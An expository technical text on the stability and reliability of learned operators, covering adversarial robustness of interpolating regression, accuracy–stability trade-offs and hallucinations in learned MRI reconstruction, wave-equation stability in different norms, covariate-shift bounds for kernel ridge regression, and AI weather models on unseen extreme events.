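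In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) nevertheless find that fitting the data exactly does some harm without noise. They study linear regression with normally distributed inputs and more coordinates than examples. They allow only attacks perpendicular to the true weight vector, which leave the correct answer unchanged. Any weight the model puts on perpendicular directions is an error that the attacker can exploit. Ridge regression shrinks this error faster than it increases the error along the true direction.

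The effect can be small. With twice as many coordinates as examples, a true weight vector of length 1 and r = 0.4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 0.77 for the minimum-norm interpolant and 0.75 for ridge regression with λ = 0.2. Without an attack, the same penalty raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.52. The noiseless interpolant is robust in Hao and Zhang's sense because its norm stays bounded, but Donhauser and colleagues show that a regularised fit can still do better.

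Surrogates often learn from the output of a numerical solver, whose errors can be very small. When they are, exact fitting is much less dangerous than it is for measured data, provided that the inputs determine the outputs. In the diffusion benchmark of Batlle and colleagues, however, two conductivities can have the same 202 compressed input numbers but different solutions, and the difference acts as noise in the training data.

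## When must an accurate learned operator be unstable?

Image reconstruction has the same ambiguity as the compressed conductivities in the diffusion benchmark, but on a much larger scale. This ambiguity can make the operator we want to learn unstable or even undefined.

A scanner applies a known linear operator A to an unknown image x and records y = Ax + e, where e is measurement noise. The learned operator Ψ reconstructs x from y, so a disturbance to its input is an error in the measurements. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the measurements are the amplitudes of the waves that make up the image, and recording fewer of them shortens the scan. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, but a scan that records a quarter of the waves supplies only 16,384 numbers.

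The null space of A is the set of images that A sends to zero, and in this example it has 49,152 dimensions. Adding one of these images to x leaves Ax unchanged, so the measurements contain no information about it.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner records their sum. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the measurement 1, so no method can recover both. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is (0.5, 0.5), which is off by 0.71 in either case. A method that has learned to return (1, 0) is off by 1.41 when the true image is (0, 1).

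Extra knowledge about the image can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the second pixel is always dark, the sum determines the image. Classical methods encode such knowledge explicitly, as when sparse regularisation favours images that a few building blocks can describe. Learned methods acquire this knowledge from their training images.

### The null-space bound

Images with nearly equal measurements also cause trouble. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, which SIAM Review later published, prove that a method can recover two such images only by being unstable. (The kernel in their title is the null space of A and has nothing to do with reproducing kernels.) Suppose Ψ recovers x and x′ to within η, and their measurements differ by at most η. By the triangle inequality,

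‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖.

The first and last terms are at most η, so the two outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, while the inputs are at most η apart. The local Lipschitz constant at Ax, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change for small disturbances, is therefore at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η.

If the images differ by 1 and η = 0.01, this is 98.

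To see the trade between accuracy and stability, let a be the larger of the two reconstruction errors and b the distance between the measurements. The same argument gives

a ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − Lb)/2

for a method with Lipschitz constant L. With images 1 apart and measurements 0.01 apart, a method with L = 10 must be wrong by at least 0.45 about one of them. The same arithmetic applied to the two close inputs with opposite labels, but here noise cannot explain the difference, because both images are correct answers.

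The bound also applies when the null space of A contains only zero but A nearly erases some details, as blurring does. On the heated rod, two sources that differ by the tenth wave, scaled to length 1, produce temperatures only 0.001 apart. A method that recovers both sources to within 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 967. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse this trade-off between accuracy and stability in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, for imaging problems that have enough measurements but amplify noise.

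The proof makes no assumption about how Ψ works, so the bound applies to every architecture. But it implies instability only if Ψ recovers two well-separated images with similar measurements. Sparse regularisation typically does not meet this condition because, if A satisfies suitable requirements, two sparse images with nearly equal measurements must be close. Ordinary training does not rule it out. If the training set contains even one such pair, and training drives the error on both images towards zero, the network becomes unstable.

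### False and missing details

A stable method can still produce realistic but false features, which researchers call hallucinations. Let z be a feature such as a small tumour, with ‖Az‖ ≤ δ, and suppose Ψ recovers x + z to within δ. If a patient's true image is x and the noise is at most δ, the new measurements differ from A(x + z) by at most 2δ, so the reconstruction lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + z. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is within 0.03 of an image that contains the tumour. If Ψ has instead learned to recover the healthy image, then by the same argument it removes a real tumour.

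Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network that reconstructs brain images from 20 per cent of the waves. They trained it to recover an image with two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure in the null space and a thumb that produces large measurements. When they removed both details from the brain image, the network still drew the figure but left out the thumb. They designed this experiment to provoke the failure, but they also showed that published networks, including the baseline network of the 2020 fastMRI challenge at eightfold acceleration, produce false features on test images without added noise.

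Good test scores do not rule out such errors. Gottschling and colleagues take any Lipschitz method that is accurate on a finite set of images, and a detail with small enough measurements, and construct other images from which the method drops the detail. They choose these images to make that method fail, so the theorem does not establish how often real scans resemble them.

One proposed remedy is to require AΨ(y) = y, so that the reconstruction agrees with the measurements. This requirement cannot exclude a false detail in the null space of A, because adding the detail does not change the measurements.

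Requiring realistic images can also make a method unstable. If every real two-pixel image is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the safe answer (0.5, 0.5) is unrealistic. A method that always returns (1, 0) never produces (0, 1), and one that returns each image for some values of y must jump between them. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* proves more generally that a method's Lipschitz constant grows to infinity as the method approaches perfect realism and perfect agreement with the measurements. *Looks Too Good to Be True* finds a related trade-off between realism and uncertainty in generative models.

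### Ordinary noise

The null-space bound guarantees that some small disturbance is harmful. Because Ψ is continuous, all disturbances close enough to a harmful one are harmful too, so random noise that can take any value has a positive probability of causing a failure. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that such failures are not rare, but a positive probability can be extremely small. With 16,384 measurements, the component of random noise in the worst direction is typically only 1/128 of the noise's length. Their theorem gives a probability close to 1 only for noise whose average is itself harmful.

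Their experiments include both kinds of noise. For AUTOMAP, a learned MRI method, they centred the noise on disturbances computed by attacking a different image. This produced severe artefacts that a practitioner would easily recognise as errors. For another network, DeepMRI-net, noise with an average of zero was enough to make a real feature disappear, and the image still looked plausible. These few examples don't show how often such failures occur.

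*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a method for reconstructing accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, but 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. The study compared these sequences with standard scans, which take more measurements, so it does not separate the effect of the reconstruction method from that of the faster scan.

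### Are classical methods more robust?

In other experiments, Genzel, Macdonald and März found trained networks about as robust as classical methods (*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Gottschling and colleagues accept that worst-case noise can also harm sparse regularisation, though they consider the damage arguably less dramatic. They also cite studies in which sparse regularisation withstood such noise, and suggest that its reliability depends on the implementation. In one comparison on MRI with several receiver coils, high acceleration made the problem itself ill-conditioned, which may explain part of the instability.

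These findings are compatible with the null-space bound, which applies only to methods that recover nearly invisible details. A network that blurs those details can be as stable as a classical method. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate this by adapting an experiment by Genzel and colleagues. They trained three versions of the same network, ItNet, on the same images, using about 17 per cent of the waves each time. The training measurements had no noise for one version, a little for another and a lot for the third. The more noise a version was trained with, the more stable it was under attack and the less accurate it was on clean measurements. A fair comparison between a network and a classical method therefore has to report both accuracy and stability.

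The noise level also affects how much accuracy one can reasonably expect. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) notes that networks often fail to produce highly accurate solutions under even very small noise. But it shows that when the noise is large, they can produce solutions whose errors are small compared with the noise. This requires an inverse that a Lipschitz network can approximate well on the relevant inputs.

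### Measuring the ambiguity

Iagaru and colleagues turn the theory into a test that does not need the true image. For a measurement y, they define the feasible set as all plausible images that could have produced y with noise below a given level. The set's diameter is the largest distance between two of its members. Any method has an error of at least half the diameter for some feasible image. If a reconstruction is plausible and consistent with y, both it and the true image belong to the feasible set, so its error cannot exceed the diameter.

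The ambiguity can differ greatly between measurements. Suppose the two-pixel scanner has no noise and each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. If the sum is 1, the feasible set runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and has diameter 1.41. If the sum is 0.1, it runs from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) and has diameter 0.14. The scanner therefore determines dark images much more precisely than images of medium brightness.

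Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some false detail is unavoidable. A method transfers small details from one image to another if it responds too little to noise, or if its reconstructions agree with the measurements and differ too little from one another. "Small" here is relative to the diameter of the feasible set. The results extend the earlier theory to nonlinear scanners with additive noise.

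Their algorithms estimate the diameters from a sample of plausible images. The experiments cover handwritten digits, accelerated MRI and satellite images. The estimates converge to the true values under suitable assumptions about the sampling, but they depend heavily on which images are sampled. If none shows a certain rare lesion, for example, the estimated diameter cannot include the uncertainty about that lesion and may be too small.

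### Stability depends on the norm

The null-space bound holds for any norm, but an operator may be stable in one norm and unstable in another. *On L^∞ stability for wave propagation and for linear inverse problems* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2024) studies an example where the operator runs forward in time and no measurements are missing. The wave equation ∂²u/∂t² = Δu describes an undamped wave in three-dimensional space. If the wave starts from rest in the state f, the operator B maps f to the wave's state at time 1.

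B is stable in the mean-square norm. It multiplies each component of frequency |ξ| by cos(2π|ξ|), which lies between −1 and 1, so B never increases the integral of the squared wave.

The largest pointwise value can behave very differently. Suppose the initial state depends only on the distance from the origin, f(x) = g(|x|). For such a wave, the product of the distance ρ and u satisfies the wave equation in one dimension, whose solution is the average of two copies of the initial profile moving in opposite directions:

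ρu(t, ρ) = [(t + ρ)g(t + ρ) − (t − ρ)g(t − ρ)]/2 for ρ < t.

Dividing by ρ and letting it shrink to zero gives the derivative of t·g(t), so the value at the origin is

u(t, 0) = g(t) + t·g′(t).

At time 1, the wave at the origin therefore depends on the slope of the initial state at distance 1. A small ripple can be arbitrarily steep. Alaifari and colleagues perturb a larger wave with profiles that rise smoothly from −1 to 0 within a window of width w around that distance, scaled by 0.01. With w = 1/32, the slope of the unscaled profile at the centre of the window is at least about 32, so the perturbation reaches at least 0.01 × (32 − 0.5) ≈ 0.3 at the origin. With w = 0.0001, it reaches about 100.

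The ripple grows because it starts on a sphere and all parts of it arrive at the centre together. The peak adds little to the mean-square norm because its height is of order 1/w but it fills a ball of radius of order w, so it contributes only order w to the integral of the square.

A surrogate that approximates B accurately in the maximum norm (the largest pointwise value) must therefore be unstable in that norm, even if its mean-square Lipschitz constant is controlled. The choice of norm also matters for network design. Some convolutional networks imitate wave-like equations to preserve energy, and Alaifari and colleagues conclude from their linear example that the resulting stability does not extend directly to the maximum norm.

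One way to restore stability is to replace B with an operator that filters the initial state f twice. The operator first multiplies f by a function h that fades at large distances. It then splits the result into waves and multiplies each wave, of frequency ξ, by a function κ that suppresses high frequencies and by the usual factor cos(2π|ξ|). Recombining the waves gives the filtered solution.

The absolute value of the output at any point is at most the integral of the absolute amplitudes of its waves. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this integral is at most ‖κ‖ times the mean-square norm of hf, and that norm is at most ‖h‖ times the largest value of |f|. The output's largest absolute value is therefore at most ‖κ‖‖h‖ times that of f, and this factor is finite.

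If both filters are sharp cut-offs at radius 1/α, this factor is 4π/(3α³). It grows from about 4.2 at α = 1 to about 4,200 at α = 0.1, so the stability guarantee weakens rapidly as the filters let more through.

With smooth filters of suitable form, the method is equivalent to fading out the distant part of f, blurring the result and then solving the ordinary wave equation, so an engineer can place the filters in front of an existing solver. Since B does not increase the mean-square norm, the mean-square error is at most the size of the difference between f and its filtered version. The error tends to zero for every f of finite mean-square norm as the filters remove less of f, but no single setting keeps it small for all f. For example, a sharp frequency cut-off at 10 completely removes a wave of frequency 20.

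Alaifari and colleagues apply the same idea to inverse problems, because classical regularisation controls Hilbert-space norms but may not control the largest pointwise value. They use a modified spectral filter that is stable with respect to both.

### Choosing a stable approximation

For image reconstruction, Tikhonov regularisation returns (A\*A + λ)⁻¹A\*y. It amplifies an error in y by at most 1/(2√λ), the same factor as for label errors in kernel regression. In reconstruction, y is the input, so this factor bounds the effect of perturbing the input.

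Tikhonov regularisation is stable but biased. Along a direction that A multiplies by s, it loses a fraction λ/(s² + λ) of the image's component. Two images of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions along a line with s = 0.01 are 1 apart, and their measurements are 0.01 apart, so we can compare the error of Tikhonov regularisation with the smallest error that the null-space argument allows.

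| Permitted Lipschitz constant | λ | Smallest possible error | Error of Tikhonov regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 98 | 0.000026 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

No method can do better than Tikhonov regularisation on this pair at a Lipschitz constant of 50. Improvement is possible at 98, because Tikhonov regularisation also has to keep other directions stable and does not use the fact that only two images are possible.

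In the null space, s = 0 and the bias is 100 per cent for every λ. Tikhonov regularisation leaves this part of the image blank, so it adds no false detail there but misses all the real detail. A network fills it in with guesses based on its training images, which can make the picture much more accurate if new images resemble them. Gottschling and colleagues see promise in training that encourages stability and in combining networks with classical methods. They warn that copying the structure of a classical algorithm in a network is not enough, and that there is no simple rule for how much noise to add in training.

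## What do the guarantees promise when inputs come from a new distribution?

Accuracy guarantees for kernel regression bound the average error over P, the distribution of the training inputs, so they rely on new inputs resembling the training inputs. Under covariate shift, new inputs come from a different distribution Q, but the true function f₀ stays the same.

Let p and q be the densities of the two distributions, and suppose that q(x) ≤ B·p(x) at every x. Then

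∫ (f − f₀)² q ≤ B ∫ (f − f₀)² p,

so the mean squared error grows at most B-fold, whatever method produced f. If the training inputs are uniform on an interval and the new ones are uniform on its left fifth, then B = 5. The error really does grow fivefold if the model makes all its mistakes in that fifth.

### Choosing λ for the new distribution

An analyst who knows B before fitting can do better than this. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove that if f₀ belongs to the RKHS and λ is at least 10κ²/n, the mean squared error of KRR under Q is, with high probability, at most

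4λB‖f₀‖² + 80σ²B · (log n/n) · N(λB).

The first term bounds the squared bias, and the second bounds the variance. N is the effective dimension, the number of directions that the penalty barely shrinks, computed here from the kernel's eigenvalues under Q.

The product λB appears because some directions may have smaller eigenvalues under the training distribution P than under Q. The mean square of any function under P is at least 1/B times its mean square under Q, so a direction with eigenvalue t under Q can have an eigenvalue as small as t/B under P. KRR then keeps a share (t/B)/(t/B + λ) = t/(t + λB) of the signal in that direction, as if the penalty were B times larger. The variance is also multiplied by B, so apart from the logarithm, the bound is the same as for n/B examples and a penalty of λB with no shift. The best λ is therefore the best penalty for n/B examples without a shift, divided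 by B.

If the eigenvalues are 1/j², then ignoring constants and logarithms, the best λ is of order n^(−2/3)·B^(−1/3) and the error is of order (B/n)^(2/3). With a million examples and B = 1,000, the λ that suits P would be 0.0001, and the bound on the error under Q would be 0.1. Reducing λ tenfold lowers the bound to 0.01.

No method can guarantee a rate that is better by more than a factor of log n. For each B, Ma and colleagues construct a pair of distributions for which every estimator has a worst-case error of at least this order. KRR attains the rate using only an upper bound on the density ratio, and it weights all examples equally.

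The bound's constants are too large to certify a particular model. With 8,000 examples, σ = 1, ‖f₀‖ = 1 and the same eigenvalues, the smallest value of the bound is about 0.77 for B = 1 and 2.2 for B = 5. For comparison, predicting zero everywhere has an error of at most 1.

The smaller λ also weakens the stability guarantees. A tenfold reduction multiplies the bounds on the effect of label errors and on the RKHS norm by 3.2. Accuracy under Q can require this larger norm. Ma and colleagues show this by studying least squares restricted to functions of norm at most 1, which is optimal without a shift when ‖f₀‖ ≤ 1. Under a shift, its worst-case error can be of order B³/n² or more. For n = 8,000 and B = 400, with constants set to one, this is 1, compared with 0.14 for KRR. The restricted fit is the function of norm at most 1 that is closest to the data under P, but it can be far from f₀ under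 Q. In simulations of these problems, the squared norm of the KRR fit grew steadily with B, although f₀ had norm 1.

### What reweighting adds

If the density ratio ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x) is unbounded, no finite B exists. The usual remedy is to minimise

(1/n) Σ ρ(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

Weighting each training example by ρ = q/p gives more influence to inputs that are common under Q but rare under P. The weighted training error of any fixed function then equals, on average, its error under Q. But a single example with a very large weight can dominate the fit, so Ma and colleagues cap the weights at √(nV²), where V² is the average of ρ² under P. For kernels with bounded eigenfunctions, this estimator has the same rate as before, up to logarithmic factors, with V² in place of B.

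V² is never larger than B and can be finite when B is infinite. If n = 10,000 and V² = 9.5, the cap is about 308. The average of ρ under Q equals V², so by Markov's inequality at most 9.5/308, or about 3 per cent, of new inputs fall where the cap applies.

Reweighting also matters when no function in the chosen space matches f₀. For example, the best straight line for x² has slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 and slope 3 on the interval from 1 to 2, so the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. If the space contains f₀, the same function is best under every distribution. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that an unbiased estimate of the error under Q generally requires weights even when finding the best predictor does not.

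In practice, one must estimate ρ from samples of both distributions. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation with the Nyström method, which builds the fitted function from kernel bumps at only m of the n training inputs but still uses all n labels. As with random features, this takes on the order of nm² operations. For bounded weights, the paper's error bound has the same rate as the full method. In the least favourable case it considers, about √n·log n bumps are enough for an error of order n^(−1/2).

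They tested the method on four activity-recognition datasets, training on one person and testing on another. Weighting reduced the mean squared error by 38 to 51 per cent compared with plain KRR. The Nyström version was about as accurate as the full weighted version and trained 20 to 340 times faster. On the largest dataset, WISDM, with 25,000 examples, it cut training time from 3,364 seconds to 9.9. Its error was 4.7, compared with 4.8 for the full weighted version and 7.8 for plain KRR.

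These results support weighting, but they don't test the theorem about unweighted KRR. The experiments used cross-validation to choose λ, and unless it included data from the second person, it wouldn't systematically favor the smaller value given by the theorem. A second person may also move differently during the same activity, which would change both the inputs and their relation to the output.

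### How demanding is a bounded density ratio?

Suppose the training inputs have d independent standard normal coordinates, and the new inputs have the same distribution but with every coordinate scaled by 0.9. The ratio of the new density to the training density is largest at the origin, where it equals 0.9^(−d). If the coordinates are instead scaled by 1.1, the ratio grows without limit away from the origin.

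| Coordinates | B, shrunk by 10% | V², shrunk by 10% | B, stretched by 10% | V², stretched by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.02 | infinite | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | infinite | 1.3 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 6.3 | infinite | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁸ | infinite | 6 × 10⁹ |

With 100 coordinates, V² is still small enough for the weighted bound to be useful, but B is either 38,000 or infinite. Neither V² nor B is useful with 1,000 coordinates.

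The inputs to an operator surrogate are functions, which have infinitely many coordinates. Let P be the distribution of a Gaussian random function X = Σ √vⱼ·ξⱼeⱼ, where the eⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vⱼ are positive variances with a finite sum, and the ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables. Let Q be the distribution of 0.9X. If we square the first m coordinates of X and divide each square by its variance vⱼ, the average of the results tends to 1 as m grows, by the law of large numbers. For 0.9X, the same average tends to 0.81. P therefore gives probability one to the functions with limit 1, and Q gives probability one to those with limit 0.81. These sets are disjoint, so there is no density ratio to bound or to use as a weight.

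The Feldman–Hájek theorem states that any two Gaussian distributions on a Hilbert space either have density ratios in both directions or are concentrated on disjoint sets. In the disjoint case, putting the functions on a grid restores the density ratio, but its bound B grows exponentially as the grid is refined, even though the physical change stays the same. For 202 independent normal coordinates, the number of inputs in the diffusion benchmark, shrinking each one by 10 per cent gives a B of almost two billion.

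An engineer who can still run the numerical solver can avoid the problem by adding examples from Q to the training set. If a fraction a of the training inputs comes from Q, the density of the mixture is at least a·q, so the ratio of q to the mixture density is at most 1/a. With 1 per cent of the examples from Q, B is at most 100 in any dimension, even if Q and the original training distribution lie on disjoint sets. The engineer must know in advance what the new inputs will be like.

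### A bound for small displacements

Halving B or V² is a poor measure of progress when the new inputs are nearly the same functions as the old ones. A better measure here is the Wasserstein distance, the quantity called the Kantorovich metric in the discussion of suspect training data. It is defined as

W(P, Q) = min E‖X − X′‖,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing a random input X from P with a random input X′ from Q.

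Let L̂ be a Lipschitz constant of the fitted function f and L\* one of the true function f₀. For any pair of inputs, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x′) − f₀(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f₀(x)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f₀(x) − f₀(x′)|.

The last two terms are at most L̂‖x − x′‖ and L\*‖x − x′‖. Averaging over the best pairing of X and X′ shows that

mean error under Q ≤ mean error under P + (L̂ + L\*)·W(P, Q).

The error is the absolute error, or its norm if the output is a function. The same bound holds for the root-mean-square error if W is computed by averaging the squared distances and then taking the square root. The inequality also covers an attacker who moves every input by at most r, since W is then at most r, provided that the error is measured against the true output at the moved input.

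Shrinking a random function X by 10 per cent moves it by a tenth of its norm, so W is at most 0.1·E‖X‖. If the variances are vⱼ = 1/j², then E‖X‖ is at most 1.28 and W is at most 0.13, even though the two distributions are concentrated on disjoint sets.

Let X be the heat source in the rod, with the eⱼ as its waves. The true map from source to temperature has L\* = 0.10. If a surrogate has L̂ = 0.20, its mean error rises by at most 0.04. This bound is informative, because the typical size of the temperature is 0.10, but it is cautious. If the surrogate is linear, for example, its error is also linear in the source, so shrinking the source by 10 per cent shrinks the error by 10 per cent.

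For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth ℓ, one can take L̂ = √2‖f‖/ℓ. The constant L\* has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as an estimate for the differential equation. No amount of data from P can determine it, because f₀ may be steep where P has no inputs.

### Far from the data

W can be small even when a few inputs move very far. If 1 per cent of the inputs move by a distance of 10 and the rest do not move, W is at most 0.1. The average error then changes little, but the bound is almost useless for the inputs that moved.

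At distance h from the nearest training input, a Gaussian-kernel model's prediction has magnitude at most Σ|αᵢ|·exp(−h²/ℓ²), so it approaches zero as h grows, regardless of the true value, as it did at the depots between the weather stations. A surrogate of this kind, trained on weak heat sources to predict the rod's temperature, would predict almost zero for a source far stronger than any in the training set, even though the true temperature rises in proportion to the source.

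Other methods extrapolate differently, but none can be reliable far from the training inputs without further assumptions, such as that the map is linear or obeys a conservation law. Suppose we know only that f₀ has Lipschitz constant L\* and that all the labels are exactly zero. The functions +L\*h(x) and −L\*h(x), where h(x) is the distance from x to the nearest training input, both fit the data and satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Any prediction at x is wrong by at least L\*h(x) for one of them.

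### Surrogates for waves

*Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation* (Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound for neural operators from the same distance. The derivation uses properties of Gaussian distributions on function spaces and the dual form of W, which is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The neural operator in the paper takes the speed of sound at each point of a square 1.27 km wide and predicts the pressure of a 15-hertz wave.

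Lara Benitez and colleagues modified the Fourier neural operator (FNO) by adding shortcuts around its layers, and in one version they also dropped layers at random during training. With 25,000 training examples, the average relative error on fresh inputs from the training distribution was 16 per cent for the standard FNO, 9.6 per cent for a modified network of the same size and 4.4 per cent for the deeper version with dropped layers, which has about five times as many parameters. They report that the modified design still produced reasonable waves when they changed the roughness, range or directional structure of the sound speeds, while the earlier networks failed.

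They caution that their estimates of the Lipschitz constants are not tight and that the theory does not completely explain this behaviour. Such bounds are especially difficult for waves. If sound travels at 1.5 km per second throughout, the wavelength is 100 metres and about 12.7 wavelengths fit across the square. Reducing the speed by 4 per cent adds half a wavelength, which turns a crest at the far side into a trough. Because such a small change in speed changes the wave so much, the true operator has a large Lipschitz constant, L\*, which alone can make the bound larger than the wave.

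### Weather that the models have never seen

Weather models are a severe test because they are used daily and the most damaging events are rare. A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state several hours later. It produces longer forecasts by repeating this step.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, FourCastNet. They removed every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which was a quarter of the data. This roughly excludes tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control model, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They then used both models to forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, in which the pressure falls below 970 hectopascals.

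The control model followed the storms fairly well, though it underestimated their strength. The model trained without strong storms predicted pressures only slightly below 980 hPa. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet the two models were similarly accurate for global weather, so an average test score would not have revealed the difference.

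The density ratio helps to explain the design. Samples with a pressure below 970 make up about 5 per cent of the full training set. If Q consists of only these samples, B is about 20 for the full set, but no finite B exists once they are removed from it.

However, the range of a single variable does not determine whether an input is new. The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 outside the tropics, but those storms had a different physical mechanism and did not help the model. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

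*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a leading numerical model based on physical equations, on a larger set of events. The set contains every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month: 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

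The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all weather in 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as they would if the predictions were capped near the old record.

Selecting events by their outcome can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, but HRES also performed better when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecasts instead. Many of the records belong to the same heatwaves, so there are far fewer independent events than records. The learned models in this comparison are also trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out peaks even without a change of distribution, so the new distribution may not be the only cause of their underestimates.

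Newer models predict a whole distribution of outcomes and avoid some of this smoothing. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, FGN and GenCast, with the European physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN predicted the storm's location better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored. Judging by its average score, it typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times the probability density that the physics-based ensemble did. But both learned models underestimated peak winds early in the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average.

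Sun and colleagues offer a reason for such a difference between location and strength. The large-scale winds around a cyclone mostly determine its path, and those winds are not rare. Their model trained without strong storms predicted the paths about as well as the model trained on all the data.
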